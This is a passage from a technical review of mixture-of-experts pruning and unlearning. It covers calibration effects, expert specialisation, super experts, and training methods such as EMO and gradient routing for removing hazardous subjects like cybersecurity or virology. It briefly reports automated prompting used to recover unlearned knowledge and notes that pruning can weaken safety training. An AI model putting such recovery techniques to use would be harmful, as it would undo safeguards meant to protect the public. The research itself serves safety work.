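Suppose three experts contribute (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2) on a single token, so the layer's output is (1, 2), and only one expert can be kept. Their gains are −8, −15 and 4, so the method keeps the third, which leaves an error of length 1. Keeping the first, which has the largest contribution, would leave an error of length 3.6. The first two can be removed because their contributions nearly cancel out. The formula ignores the experts that the router would promote in place of the removed ones, although a separate term accounts for changes in routing when the method decides how many experts each layer should keep.

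This selection method preserved more ability than earlier ones, but general knowledge still fell. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.3% of its average score on six multiple-choice tests, but its MMLU score fell from 77.8% to 60.5%, a loss of about a third after correcting for guessing. The smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 55.1% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team also did runs calibrated on mathematics or code, but did not test those models on other subjects.

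### Mathematics text that did no visible harm

Salim and colleagues did test across subjects, pruning gpt-oss-20b with different calibration texts. In each layer, their method looks for the set of experts whose combined output best matches the layer's original output on 64 calibration samples.

| Calibration text | MathQA (mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 36.5 | 56.3 |
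| Competition mathematics | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| General web text | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Private corpus in Traditional Chinese | 40.5 | 61.1 |

Calibrating on mathematics did not lower the MMLU score, and the choice between mathematics and web text changed the score on either test by only two or three points. Salim and colleagues suggest that the experts overlap because training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, including to experts that suit them less well.

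Their result is hard to apply to Kimi-K2. Each pruned model scored higher than the full one, so pruning probably changed how the model answers, as it seems to have done with D-Pruner on PubMedQA. That change could hide a small loss of knowledge. Performance also peaked with about three-quarters of the experts kept and fell below the original once more than about half were removed. Removing fewer experts leaves room for those that serve other subjects, so the calibration text matters less.

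### Charts that came back with the right data

Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect in models that handle images as well as text, where the same experts process both kinds of token. Kim measures how much the layer's output changes without each expert, separately for text tokens and for the image tokens that get the least attention from the text, which mostly show background. The method keeps experts that matter for the text and deletes those that matter mainly for the background.

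The calibration set was 1,000 conversations, mostly about ordinary photographs. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 85.3% to 69.6% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Kim then replaced 300 of the conversations with examples of reasoning about charts, and the pruned model scored 83.5%. The mixture won back 13.9 of the 15.7 lost points, so nearly nine-tenths of the damage came from leaving charts out of the calibration set. (For individual weights, the comparable share was between a third and a little over a half.)

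Adding chart data caused almost no loss on the other three image tests, and the score on one of them rose by 4.1 points. The model could evidently keep the chart experts without losing much on the other tests, and the photograph-based calibration had ranked those experts too low. Kim tried the mixture only on Qwen3-VL, and the comparison covers only image benchmarks.

Scores on text-only tests fell sharply. When Kim removed half the experts of Gemma 4, a 26-billion-weight Google model released in 2026, its score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 80.3% to 51.8%. REAP, which Kim ran for comparison, lowered the score to 41.0%. After correction for guessing, the model pruned with REAP kept 29% of the original score.

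### Other languages in production

Multiple-choice tests can also miss a loss of languages. Salim and colleagues calibrated on English text alone and tested gpt-oss-20b in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. English calibration held up well under moderate pruning and did not fall behind calibration in the tested language until the pruning was deeper. But the model only had to pick answers in these tests, so they don't measure whether it can still write in each language.

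In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), of the web-hosting company Hostinger, tested how well pruned models write. They used REAP on Qwen3-30B and on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a 2026 Nvidia model of the same size. They calibrated on 5,666 conversations from the company's products, at least 68% English by volume. In one of the five test tasks, the model writes a short advertising text for a web address in a requested language, and another language model judges the result. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed and two ways the non-English ones went wrong.

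| Model | Experts removed | English texts passed | Other texts passed | Others with only the opening in English | Others in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 98.2 | 92.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 99.4 | 76.6 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 96.8 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron | 0% | 92.7 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 14.0 |
| Nemotron | 25% | 93.3 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
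| Nemotron | 50% | 96.2 | 24.5 | 36.9 | 25.4 |

The pass rate in English hardly changed, while the rate in other languages fell by more than a quarter in Qwen3-30B and by more than half in Nemotron. Part of the drop occurred because the English instructions ask for a text that begins "This domain is", and the pruned models often copied those words before continuing in the right language. If the half-size Qwen3-30B had copied the English opening and chosen the wrong language only as often as the full model did, its pass rate would have been 82.5%. These two errors therefore explain about 60% of its loss, and weaker writing in the other languages may explain much of the rest.

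This evidence does not show that English calibration caused the gap, because Rasymas and Kvedaras used one calibration set per model and never varied its languages. The gap also looks wider because English texts can't fail by leaving the opening untranslated. On the other four tasks, the difference between languages was small.

Much of the loss from pruning can be in the form of the answers, as happened on another task, writing marketing emails in HTML. Removing half the experts cut Qwen3-30B's average score from 70.2 to 45.3 out of 100, and 92% of that drop came from emails that failed a basic requirement, such as fitting on a phone screen. Answers that hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. The pruned model's emails that met every requirement averaged 76.5, close to the full model's 79.2. Only 8.7% of the calibration tokens came from answers, and the rest came from prompts.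 Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest giving answers more weight, since the failures occur in what the model writes, but they have not tested this.

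## Whether single experts hold single subjects

Deleting experts can remove a subject cleanly only if a few experts hold that subject and little else. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 was discouraging, because the model kept 87% of its AIME score after Dong and colleagues deleted the experts that ranked high for mathematics alone. Researchers who have tested the assumption more directly disagree about how far it holds.

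### Unlearning through one expert

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a model forget a subject by changing a single expert. The expert was retrained, not deleted, so this is unlearning rather than pruning, but it relies on the same idea that a particular expert holds a subject.

They first tried ordinary unlearning on two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion weights) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion). They aimed to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which they measured with four-option questions from the WMDP benchmark. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains a model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget. It lowered Qwen's score on the cybersecurity questions from 41.9% to 29.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.8% to 33.9%. After correction for guessing,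 Qwen had lost about three quarters of its general knowledge. The same methods generally did less damage to models without experts.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the problem to the router. On a narrow subject, six to nine of the 64 experts in a DeepSeek layer handle most of the tokens. As unlearning proceeded, the router increasingly chose other experts instead.

The four-expert layer from the introduction shows why this is a problem. A and B run on a token, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and C is next with 0.5. Suppose A holds the unwanted knowledge. Unlearning can make the model fail on the subject either by changing A or by pushing A's score below 0.5, so that C runs in its place. In the second case, A keeps the knowledge, while further training damages C, which the model may need for something else.

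Freezing the routers did not prevent the shift, because retraining the experts in earlier layers changes the input to each router. When the researchers trained only the experts, Qwen's MMLU score still fell to 32.4%.

SEUF restricts the training to one expert. It runs about 100,000 tokens of the forget set through the model and scores each expert by its average gate value,

s_i = (1/Z) Σ_j (1/L_j) Σ_t g_it,

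where Z is the number of texts, L_j is the length of text j, and g_it is the expert's gate value on token t. The researchers take the highest-scoring expert in the whole model and train only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the weights. Any unlearning method can supply the objective. They add an anchor loss to it,

Σ_i (g_i − a_i)²,

where a_i is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. If three experts have gate values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is the target, the anchor loss is 0.26. If the values change to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it rises to 0.98, so training discourages the router from avoiding the target.

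(Ranking by gate value alone worked badly in R1, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues found that taking each expert's output into account did not change the ranking.)

The table gives the results in per cent. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the forget set. A good result is close to 25% on the cybersecurity questions and close to the original model's score on MMLU.

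| Unlearning method | Qwen: cybersecurity | Qwen: MMLU | DeepSeek: cybersecurity | DeepSeek: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

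After correction for guessing, Qwen lost 98% of its cybersecurity score and 18% of its MMLU score with RMU and SEUF. DeepSeek lost 72% of its cybersecurity score and 4% of its MMLU score. On a second benchmark, made up of questions about 100 famous people, gradient ascent with SEUF reduced DeepSeek's score from 53.8% to zero, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

### Whether the chosen expert held the knowledge

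These results show that retraining one expert can suppress a subject with a modest loss of other ability. They are weaker evidence that the subject was in that expert. In DeepSeek, retraining a random expert lowered the cybersecurity score slightly more than retraining the chosen one, though it also lowered the MMLU score by another 2.4 points. On the cybersecurity questions, the choice of expert clearly affected forgetting only in Qwen. On the questions about famous people, it mattered in both models. With RMU, DeepSeek scored 1.3% on these questions when the chosen expert was retrained and 11.8% when a random one was, while Qwen scored 7.2% and 21.1%. But retraining a random expert still removed most of DeepSeek's original score of 53.8%.

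Zhuang and colleagues also retrained the top expert of other layers in DeepSeek and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. MMLU stayed between 54.4% and 54.9% for five experts in five different layers, all with average gate values above 0.09. If one expert held the facts about a person, retraining any of the other four should not have worked equally well.

A retrained expert may be able to block knowledge that it never held. If training teaches it to produce disruptive output whenever the forget set's subject comes up, the later layers receive corrupted input and fail, wherever the knowledge is stored. The anchor loss would help the expert do this by keeping it active, but removing the loss lowered DeepSeek's MMLU score only from 54.9% to 54.4% and did not affect forgetting. Because only one expert is trained, the earlier layers and the router's input stay the same, so there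 is less of a shift in routing for the loss to prevent.

Comparisons of how many experts to retrain give mixed evidence that single experts hold single subjects. For the same amount of forgetting in DeepSeek, MMLU accuracy was 51.0% after retraining one expert, 46.5% after retraining six in the same layer, and 25.7%, about the level of random guessing, after retraining six in different layers. Retraining the layer's four shared experts along with the single one left MMLU at 35.5%, presumably because every subject depends on the shared experts. However, an existing method that retrains the most-used experts, 2.9% of DeepSeek's weights, performed about the same as SEUF on the cybersecurity task (27.4% against 27.0%, with MMLU at 51.1% against 51.0%). The two methods also performed about the same on Mixtral-8x7B. Zhuang and colleagues ran every experiment once, so small differences mean little.

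The researchers tried to recover the forgotten material only by prompting. An automated search produced 400 prompts designed to draw out answers about the famous people, and DeepSeek's score stayed at 0.01. They did not fine-tune the model on related text, which is the usual way to bring unlearned knowledge back. Deleting the retrained expert would be another simple test. If the model then answered the questions using the experts the router chose instead, the knowledge had been stored outside the deleted expert.

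### What the router responds to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that researchers have been looking for specialisation in the wrong place. The router only multiplies a token's list of numbers, h, by a matrix, P. For two tokens,

‖P h_1 − P h_2‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h_1 − h_2‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any list. Tokens with similar lists must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. (The authors prove a tighter version that treats separately the directions in which real text varies most.) On this view, an expert specialises in a region of the model's internal space, and it looks like a medical expert only if medical text happens to occupy that region.

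Dissimilar tokens can also get similar scores. If a router ignores the third number in each list, then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) get identical scores, however much they differ in meaning. In five models, Wang and colleagues found that similar tokens always had similar scores, and that dissimilar tokens sometimes did too.

They accept that subjects differ at a coarse level. When they compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics, two passages from different collections had less similar representations than two from the same collection. They think this explains the specialised experts that others have reported. They object to finer claims on the basis of three of their experiments.

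In one experiment, researchers ran solutions that 60 models had written for 30 contest mathematics questions through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled 80% of the routing. The lists for two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their combined experts, roughly the same as the lists for one model's solutions to two different questions. The routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which question it answered.

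The finding is weaker evidence against expert pruning than it sounds. An overlap of 60% by this measure means that two lists of equal length share about three quarters of their experts. EASY-EP's lists for different mathematics contests shared 84%, which is not much higher. The experiment also used only mathematical text, so it provides little evidence about whether mathematics and law use different experts.

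The other two experiments are more worrying for a developer. In Ling-mini, a small MoE model, pairs of related prompts used nearly identical experts while the model read them. Once the model began to answer, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt's routing did not predict which. In gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used the same experts in the deepest layers, again only while the model read them.

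Wang and colleagues then pruned gpt-oss-20b based on a single handwritten paragraph, keeping the 12 most-used of 32 experts in each of the last two layers. Prediction error on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%, but the error rose substantially when they added the model's answers to the test text. Calibrating only on prompts could therefore delete experts that the model needs to write answers, which may be one reason R1's own answers were much better for calibration than questions alone.

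They suspect that gpt-oss's fixed way of opening a response causes the collapse, since ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not write long reasoning, showed nothing comparable.

### Evidence that routing follows meaning

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (first titled *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*), by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues at Intel Labs, supports the opposite view. The researchers compared pairs of sentences that contain the same word, used in the same sense or in different senses (a river bank and a savings bank, for example). They also swapped the word and kept the rest of the sentence fixed. The sense of the word affected which experts R1 used, and the effect was larger than in two Mixtral models, so R1's routing does not depend only on spelling.

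That rules out a purely superficial router, but a word's sense is much narrower than a subject. A model could send the two senses of "bank" to different experts and still use both sets of experts for law, medicine and cookery. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that R1's advantage may come from having far more experts to choose from (256 per layer, against Mixtral's eight).

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Context changes the list of numbers that represents a token, and that list determines which experts process the token, so Wang and colleagues would predict routing that follows word sense. They found this effect in gpt-oss-20b, where the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday and programming contexts in the first layer, and to increasingly different ones in later layers.

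Their real disagreement is about how well a human label such as "mathematics" describes an expert, and other work gives reasons for caution about such labels. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee", a small group of experts that stays much the same whatever the subject. *MoE Lens* (2026) found some specialisation in DeepSeekMoE on English, French and mathematics text, but a small set of experts did most of the processing. If such a committee exists, keeping one subject means keeping the committee, and with it part of every other subject.

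Specialisation might also lie in combinations of experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that individual experts in six MoE models are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), while the sequence of experts a token passes through, layer by layer, is monosemantic (it responds to a single thing). If so, deleting one expert would break every path through it, including paths for other subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward blocks, especially in models that run a small share of their experts on each token.

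### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, try to settle the dispute by ranking neurons instead of experts. Their score for neuron i in expert e is

I = √( Σ_t [p(t) × a(t)]² ) × ‖w‖,

where p(t) is the expert's gate value on token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weights that carry the neuron's output. It measures how much the neuron adds to the layer's output over a text.

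Researchers scored the neurons in six MoE models on nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons. Samples from different groups shared 15–24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Subjects therefore use largely different neurons, with some in common.

The format of the text also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and written answers on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, averaged over four cut-offs, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. A developer who calibrates on exam questions may therefore be selecting neurons partly for the exam format. This problem affects several of the benchmarks in earlier sections.

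The specialised neurons are unevenly spread over the experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that made the top list for exactly one group and counted how many were in each expert. If mathematics accounts for 12% of all such neurons but 30% of those in a particular expert, that expert has 2.5 times its expected share of mathematics neurons. Experts with a significant excess for a subject made up 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of that subject's exclusive neurons. The router also sent these experts more tokens from their own subject than from other subjects.

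This explains how both sides can be right. Routing figures can show that an expert favours mathematics even though it also contains neurons for several other subjects. Deleting that expert removes a good deal of mathematical ability and some ability in medicine and code, but leaves the mathematics neurons in other experts untouched.

Zhou and colleagues then used the scores to prune neurons from all the experts. They chose which neurons to remove using 128 texts from each of eleven domains, and tested the models on 13 tasks in knowledge, mathematics and code. One version of the method adds up each neuron's importance over the domains. The other, the balanced version, first gives every domain equal weight and then takes the neuron's highest value in any of them. The table shows the average percentage of its original task scores that each model kept with 90%, 75% or 50% of its neurons.

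| Model | Summed, 90% | Summed, 75% | Summed, 50% | Balanced, 90% | Balanced, 75% | Balanced, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.4 | 92.6 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.5 | 96.8 | 83.1 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98.7 | 97.6 | 83.8 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 100.8 | 91.1 | 66.2 | 100.7 | 95.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 95.3 | 93.9 | 88.5 | 103.6 | 93.0 | 85.7 |
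| OLMoE | 95.6 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 97.2 | 89.9 | 80.1 |

Removing a quarter of the neurons caused losses of 2–10%, but removing half caused losses that varied widely. Because the method tries to protect eleven domains at once, these figures measure how well a model stays general, not how much it would lose outside a single chosen domain.

A side experiment with Qwen3-30B comes closer to answering that question. Pruned to half its neurons after calibration on all eleven domains, the model solved 4.0% of the Python problems in MBPP and 0.6% of those in HumanEval. When the same number of neurons was chosen using only the five domains that involve written answers, the model solved 66.8% and 63.4%, and it kept 80% of its multiple-choice performance. Half the neurons were therefore enough to solve most of the coding problems, but the broader calibration had kept other neurons instead.

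Choosing neurons did not always work better than choosing whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash with 75% kept, the balanced version of neuron selection beat REAP, which selects experts, by 7.8 points on MMLU and roughly matched it on code. On Qwen3-30B with 50% kept, REAP preserved more ability overall.

### Three experts that hold no subject

Some experts are very important to a model but don't belong to any subject. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B. Disabling them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while disabling three experts chosen at random raised it only to 8.71.

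| Test | Intact | Three super experts disabled | Three random experts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 59.6% | 39.3% | 59.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 34.2% | 29.8% | 34.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.5% | 76.1% | 79.5% |

The super experts sit in three successive early layers. On the first token of a text, they produce a few output values far larger than any others, which remain in the token's representation through nearly all the later layers. Attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. The token's meaning has little to do with this. The sink lets a head that has no useful information to move direct its attention where it does no harm. When Su and colleagues disabled the super experts,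 the first token lost about 90% of this attention, and every later calculation used attention scores unlike those in training.

The damage extends beyond mathematics, but a developer who had tried to delete that subject and tested only GSM8K and ARC-Easy could easily think the deletion had worked, since mathematics would fall by half and school science by 4%. The wider damage shows in MMLU, which fell by 41% after correction for guessing, and in perplexity on ordinary text. Mathematics probably suffers most here because the model has to write a long solution, as in the layer-dropping experiments.

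When Qwen3-30B wrote out long reasoning before answering, disabling the same three experts cut its scores to zero, from 80% on AIME and 43.9% on HumanEval. DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts among 15,677. Without them it scored zero on AIME and LiveCodeBench and 5.05% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. A score that far below guessing suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Su and colleagues found that nearly all the responses to one set of mathematics problems repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so a developer relying on perplexity could have missed the collapse.

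Comparing against random pruning does not prevent this mistake, because random pruning will almost always miss three particular experts among 6,144, which makes the targeted deletion look highly specific. Testing several unrelated subjects and counting the answers that never finish would be more informative. Deleting experts can also weaken a model's safety training, which tests of ability would not detect.

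Super experts should be easy to protect, because Su and colleagues found the same ones with web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, both before and after the model's later training. But if a super expert matters mainly on the first token, a calibration set of 128 texts with 2,048 tokens each contains 128 tokens that reveal its importance and about 262,000 that may not. A score based on how often the router chooses an expert could therefore rank it near the bottom, which may partly explain why pruning by that count left Qwen3-Coder with 1.0% on code.

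## Training a model so that a domain can be cut out later

Ordinary training does nothing to separate subjects within a network, and nearly every pruning study described so far started from a model trained that way. Developers can instead train a model so that each subject ends up in parts they can later keep or delete. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley, trained EMO, a mixture-of-experts model, so that a developer can keep only the parts for a chosen subject. Other groups have trained models so that a developer can delete the parts for a dangerous subject.

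### One pool of experts per document

In a standard MoE model, the router chooses experts for each token without regard to the rest of the document. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that experts in such a model tend to specialise in kinds of word, such as prepositions or proper names. Every document contains prepositions and names, so it needs most of the experts, and no small group of them works well alone.

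They changed this without labelling any text by subject. Since a document is usually about one subject, they made all its tokens choose from one limited pool of experts, while other documents could use other pools. The pool consists of the d experts with the highest average routing probability over the document,

(1/T) Σ_t p_t(i),

where p_t(i) is the probability that the router gives expert i on token t, and T is the number of tokens. Experts outside the pool then get a probability of zero, and the router rescales the others so that they add up to one:

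p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / Σ_j p_t(j), where j runs over the pool.

Take an invented document of three tokens in a layer with four experts, where each token uses one expert and the pool size is two:

| Expert | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The pool is A and B, so token 3, which would have gone to D, goes to A instead. A's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and training then adjusts A to handle the token. Over many documents on similar subjects, A and B are trained on everything those documents contain, including the ordinary words, so they can later work without C and D.

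MoE training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. Computing this penalty over only a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens to spread over all the experts, which conflicts with limiting the document to a pool of experts. Wang and colleagues computed the penalty over many more documents at once, and training became stable.

The pool size was also drawn at random for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. In a trial with 130 billion training tokens, a model trained with a fixed pool size of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

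### What a quarter of the experts can do

The main EMO model has 14 billion weights and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. It has 128 experts, including one shared by all tokens, and runs eight per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same design on the same data.

Narrowing a model to a subject meant ranking its experts by average routing probability on sample questions and keeping the top ones in each layer. Each of 16 subject areas in MMLU and 13 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version, had its own subset of experts, which was tested on that area. On average, EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts and about 3 with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

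These losses look small partly because the scores are low to begin with. The table gives EMO's MMLU score and the share of it that remains after correction for guessing. The last column shows a standard model that Wang and colleagues trained with the pool rule only for the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU | Share kept, corrected | Pool rule added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
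| 128 | 42.8% | 100% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 98% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 92% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 84% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 62% | 32.1% |

EMO therefore lost 8% of its measurable knowledge when cut to a quarter of its experts and 16% when cut to an eighth. The standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU when whole, so losing 10 or 15 points would remove 57% or 86% of its measurable knowledge. The model given the pool rule late in training kept about 80% with 32 experts, so a short extra phase of training might make an existing large MoE model much easier to narrow to one domain.

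How the experts were chosen made little difference to EMO. On the standard model, EASY-EP worked better than routing probabilities when many experts remained, but it did not prevent the collapse when few remained. A single sample, containing a question and a few worked examples, was enough to choose EMO's experts well.

The difference also shows in the models' answers. On a test question about how many more hours one boy slept than another, the standard model, cut to eight experts, repeated the number 2005 at length. EMO with eight experts worked out the right answer, 3, though it got other simple questions wrong.

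Wang and colleagues write that the full EMO model matches the standard one. It is slightly behind on four of their five measures:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The gaps are small in points, but the mathematics score is about a seventh lower.

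### Why the standard model broke and DeepSeek-R1 did not

DeepSeek-R1 performed as well in the chosen domain with half its experts as with all of them, although it was not trained to be divisible. The EMO experiments made deeper cuts to their standard model. R1 itself lost a good deal of ability when Dong and colleagues kept only a quarter of its experts.

R1 also had more experts left after each cut. Both models run eight experts per token. R1 had 128 to choose from at half size and 64 at quarter size, while the smaller model had 32 at quarter size and 16 at an eighth. A router choosing eight of 16 experts is unlikely to have one that suits an unusual word.

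Size probably matters too. R1 has about 48 times as many weights as the EMO models, and a small model has less redundancy. Qwen1.5-MoE, which is close to EMO in size, broke down even in its target domain after losing half its experts. Nobody has varied the share, the number of experts and model size separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training and that selection afterwards cannot recover it. Their evidence is strong for removing a large share of a small model, but R1 is a counterexample for removing a smaller share of a very large one.

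### What the subsets lost is unknown

Almost all the EMO experiments measure the abilities a subset keeps. Wang and colleagues tested the mathematics subset on mathematics and the law subset on law, but neither the main text nor the appendices report how one subject's subset scored on another subject.

The closest they come is MMLU's "other" category, which holds questions that fit nowhere else. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO subsets with 32 or 8 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models on specific subjects. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. The evidence is indirect, because they chose the experts for this category using questions from the category itself. A small subset may simply be bad at covering many subjects at once.

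They also compared which experts different subjects use. They took 20 million web documents sorted into 24 subjects, averaged the routing probabilities for each subject, and measured the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. It was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

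A developer cannot use routing figures like these to predict how well a model will perform on a subject after experts are deleted, because the remaining experts and the attention layers might still handle it tolerably well, as they did in R1.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. They leave this untested, as future work. A test would have to delete the experts that medicine uses most, measure medicine and the other subjects, and then retrain the model on a little medical text.

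### Experts trained apart

Training the experts separately is a more direct way to divide them by subject. *FlexOlmo* (2025) starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner trains a copy on 50 billion tokens of their own data, and the developers then combine the results as experts in one model. The version with eight experts, built from the public text and seven simulated private collections, has 37 billion weights and runs four experts per token. Branch-Train-MiX, a 2024 method from Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, also trains an expert for each predefined domain and merges them.

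An expert trained this way contains everything the model learned from its owner's data, apart from what later router training might pass on. Deleting the expert should therefore remove what the model learned from that data, although the public model may know a good deal about the same subject from its own training text. Wang and colleagues object that such methods need a label for every piece of text, fix the subjects in advance and limit how good the whole model can be. The first two objections matter less to a developer who has a particular dangerous subject in mind.

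### Steering updates into parts that will go

Training computes the gradient by working backwards from the prediction error to each weight, and then changes the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each piece of text can change. In their method, a neuron with activation a passes on

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient on its way back. The neuron therefore behaves the same whatever m is. If m is 1, the text can change the weights that produce a, and if m is 0, it can't. Developers set m to 0 for the ordinary neurons whenever the text belongs to the unwanted subject, so the network can learn that subject only in a few spare neurons, and then delete those.

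Suppose predicting a virology term needs a signal of strength 1, and the network produces this signal by adding an original weight and a spare weight that both start at zero. Ordinary training raises both to 0.5, so deleting the spare weight removes only half the signal. If virology text can change only the spare weight, training raises that weight to 1, and deleting it removes the whole signal.

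*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked the gradient at a neuron's activation, which also altered the updates to earlier layers and disrupted training, and it still let unwanted text update some of the weights meant to stay. Selective gradient masking computes the whole gradient as usual, then, for unwanted text, sets it to zero for every weight that will stay. In the paper's larger model, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer.

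They also split the training text into three groups:

| Text | Prediction uses | Text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model | Only the removable weights |
| Labelled as wanted | The model without the removable weights | Only the weights that stay |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | All weights |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the part it will lose.

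*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, at AE Studio with co-authors from Anthropic) introduces GRAM, a method that places a small feed-forward block for each sensitive subject beside the main one in every layer. The model adds the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on, without a router. During training, text about a sensitive subject always updates that subject's block. It also updates the rest of the model some of the time (half the time in the 800-million-weight model), so that the model learns the subject well enough to be useful when the block is on.

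### How much the models forgot, and the cost

Cloud and colleagues tried their method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They steered the updates for 20 tokens, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective at first, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. After a short repair on general text and then a little retraining on virology, the general loss was within 0.03 of its original value, while the virology loss was still 0.18 above its own. Perplexity therefore rose by about 3% on general text and 20% on virology, a clear difference but a modest amount of forgetting. The virology loss stayed high even when the researchers left out the 20 steered tokens, so the effect went beyond those words.

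Selective gradient masking removed much more. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the unwanted text, and compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only biology articles. The strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to read, the researchers worked out how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a share of the ordinary model's full training:

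| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
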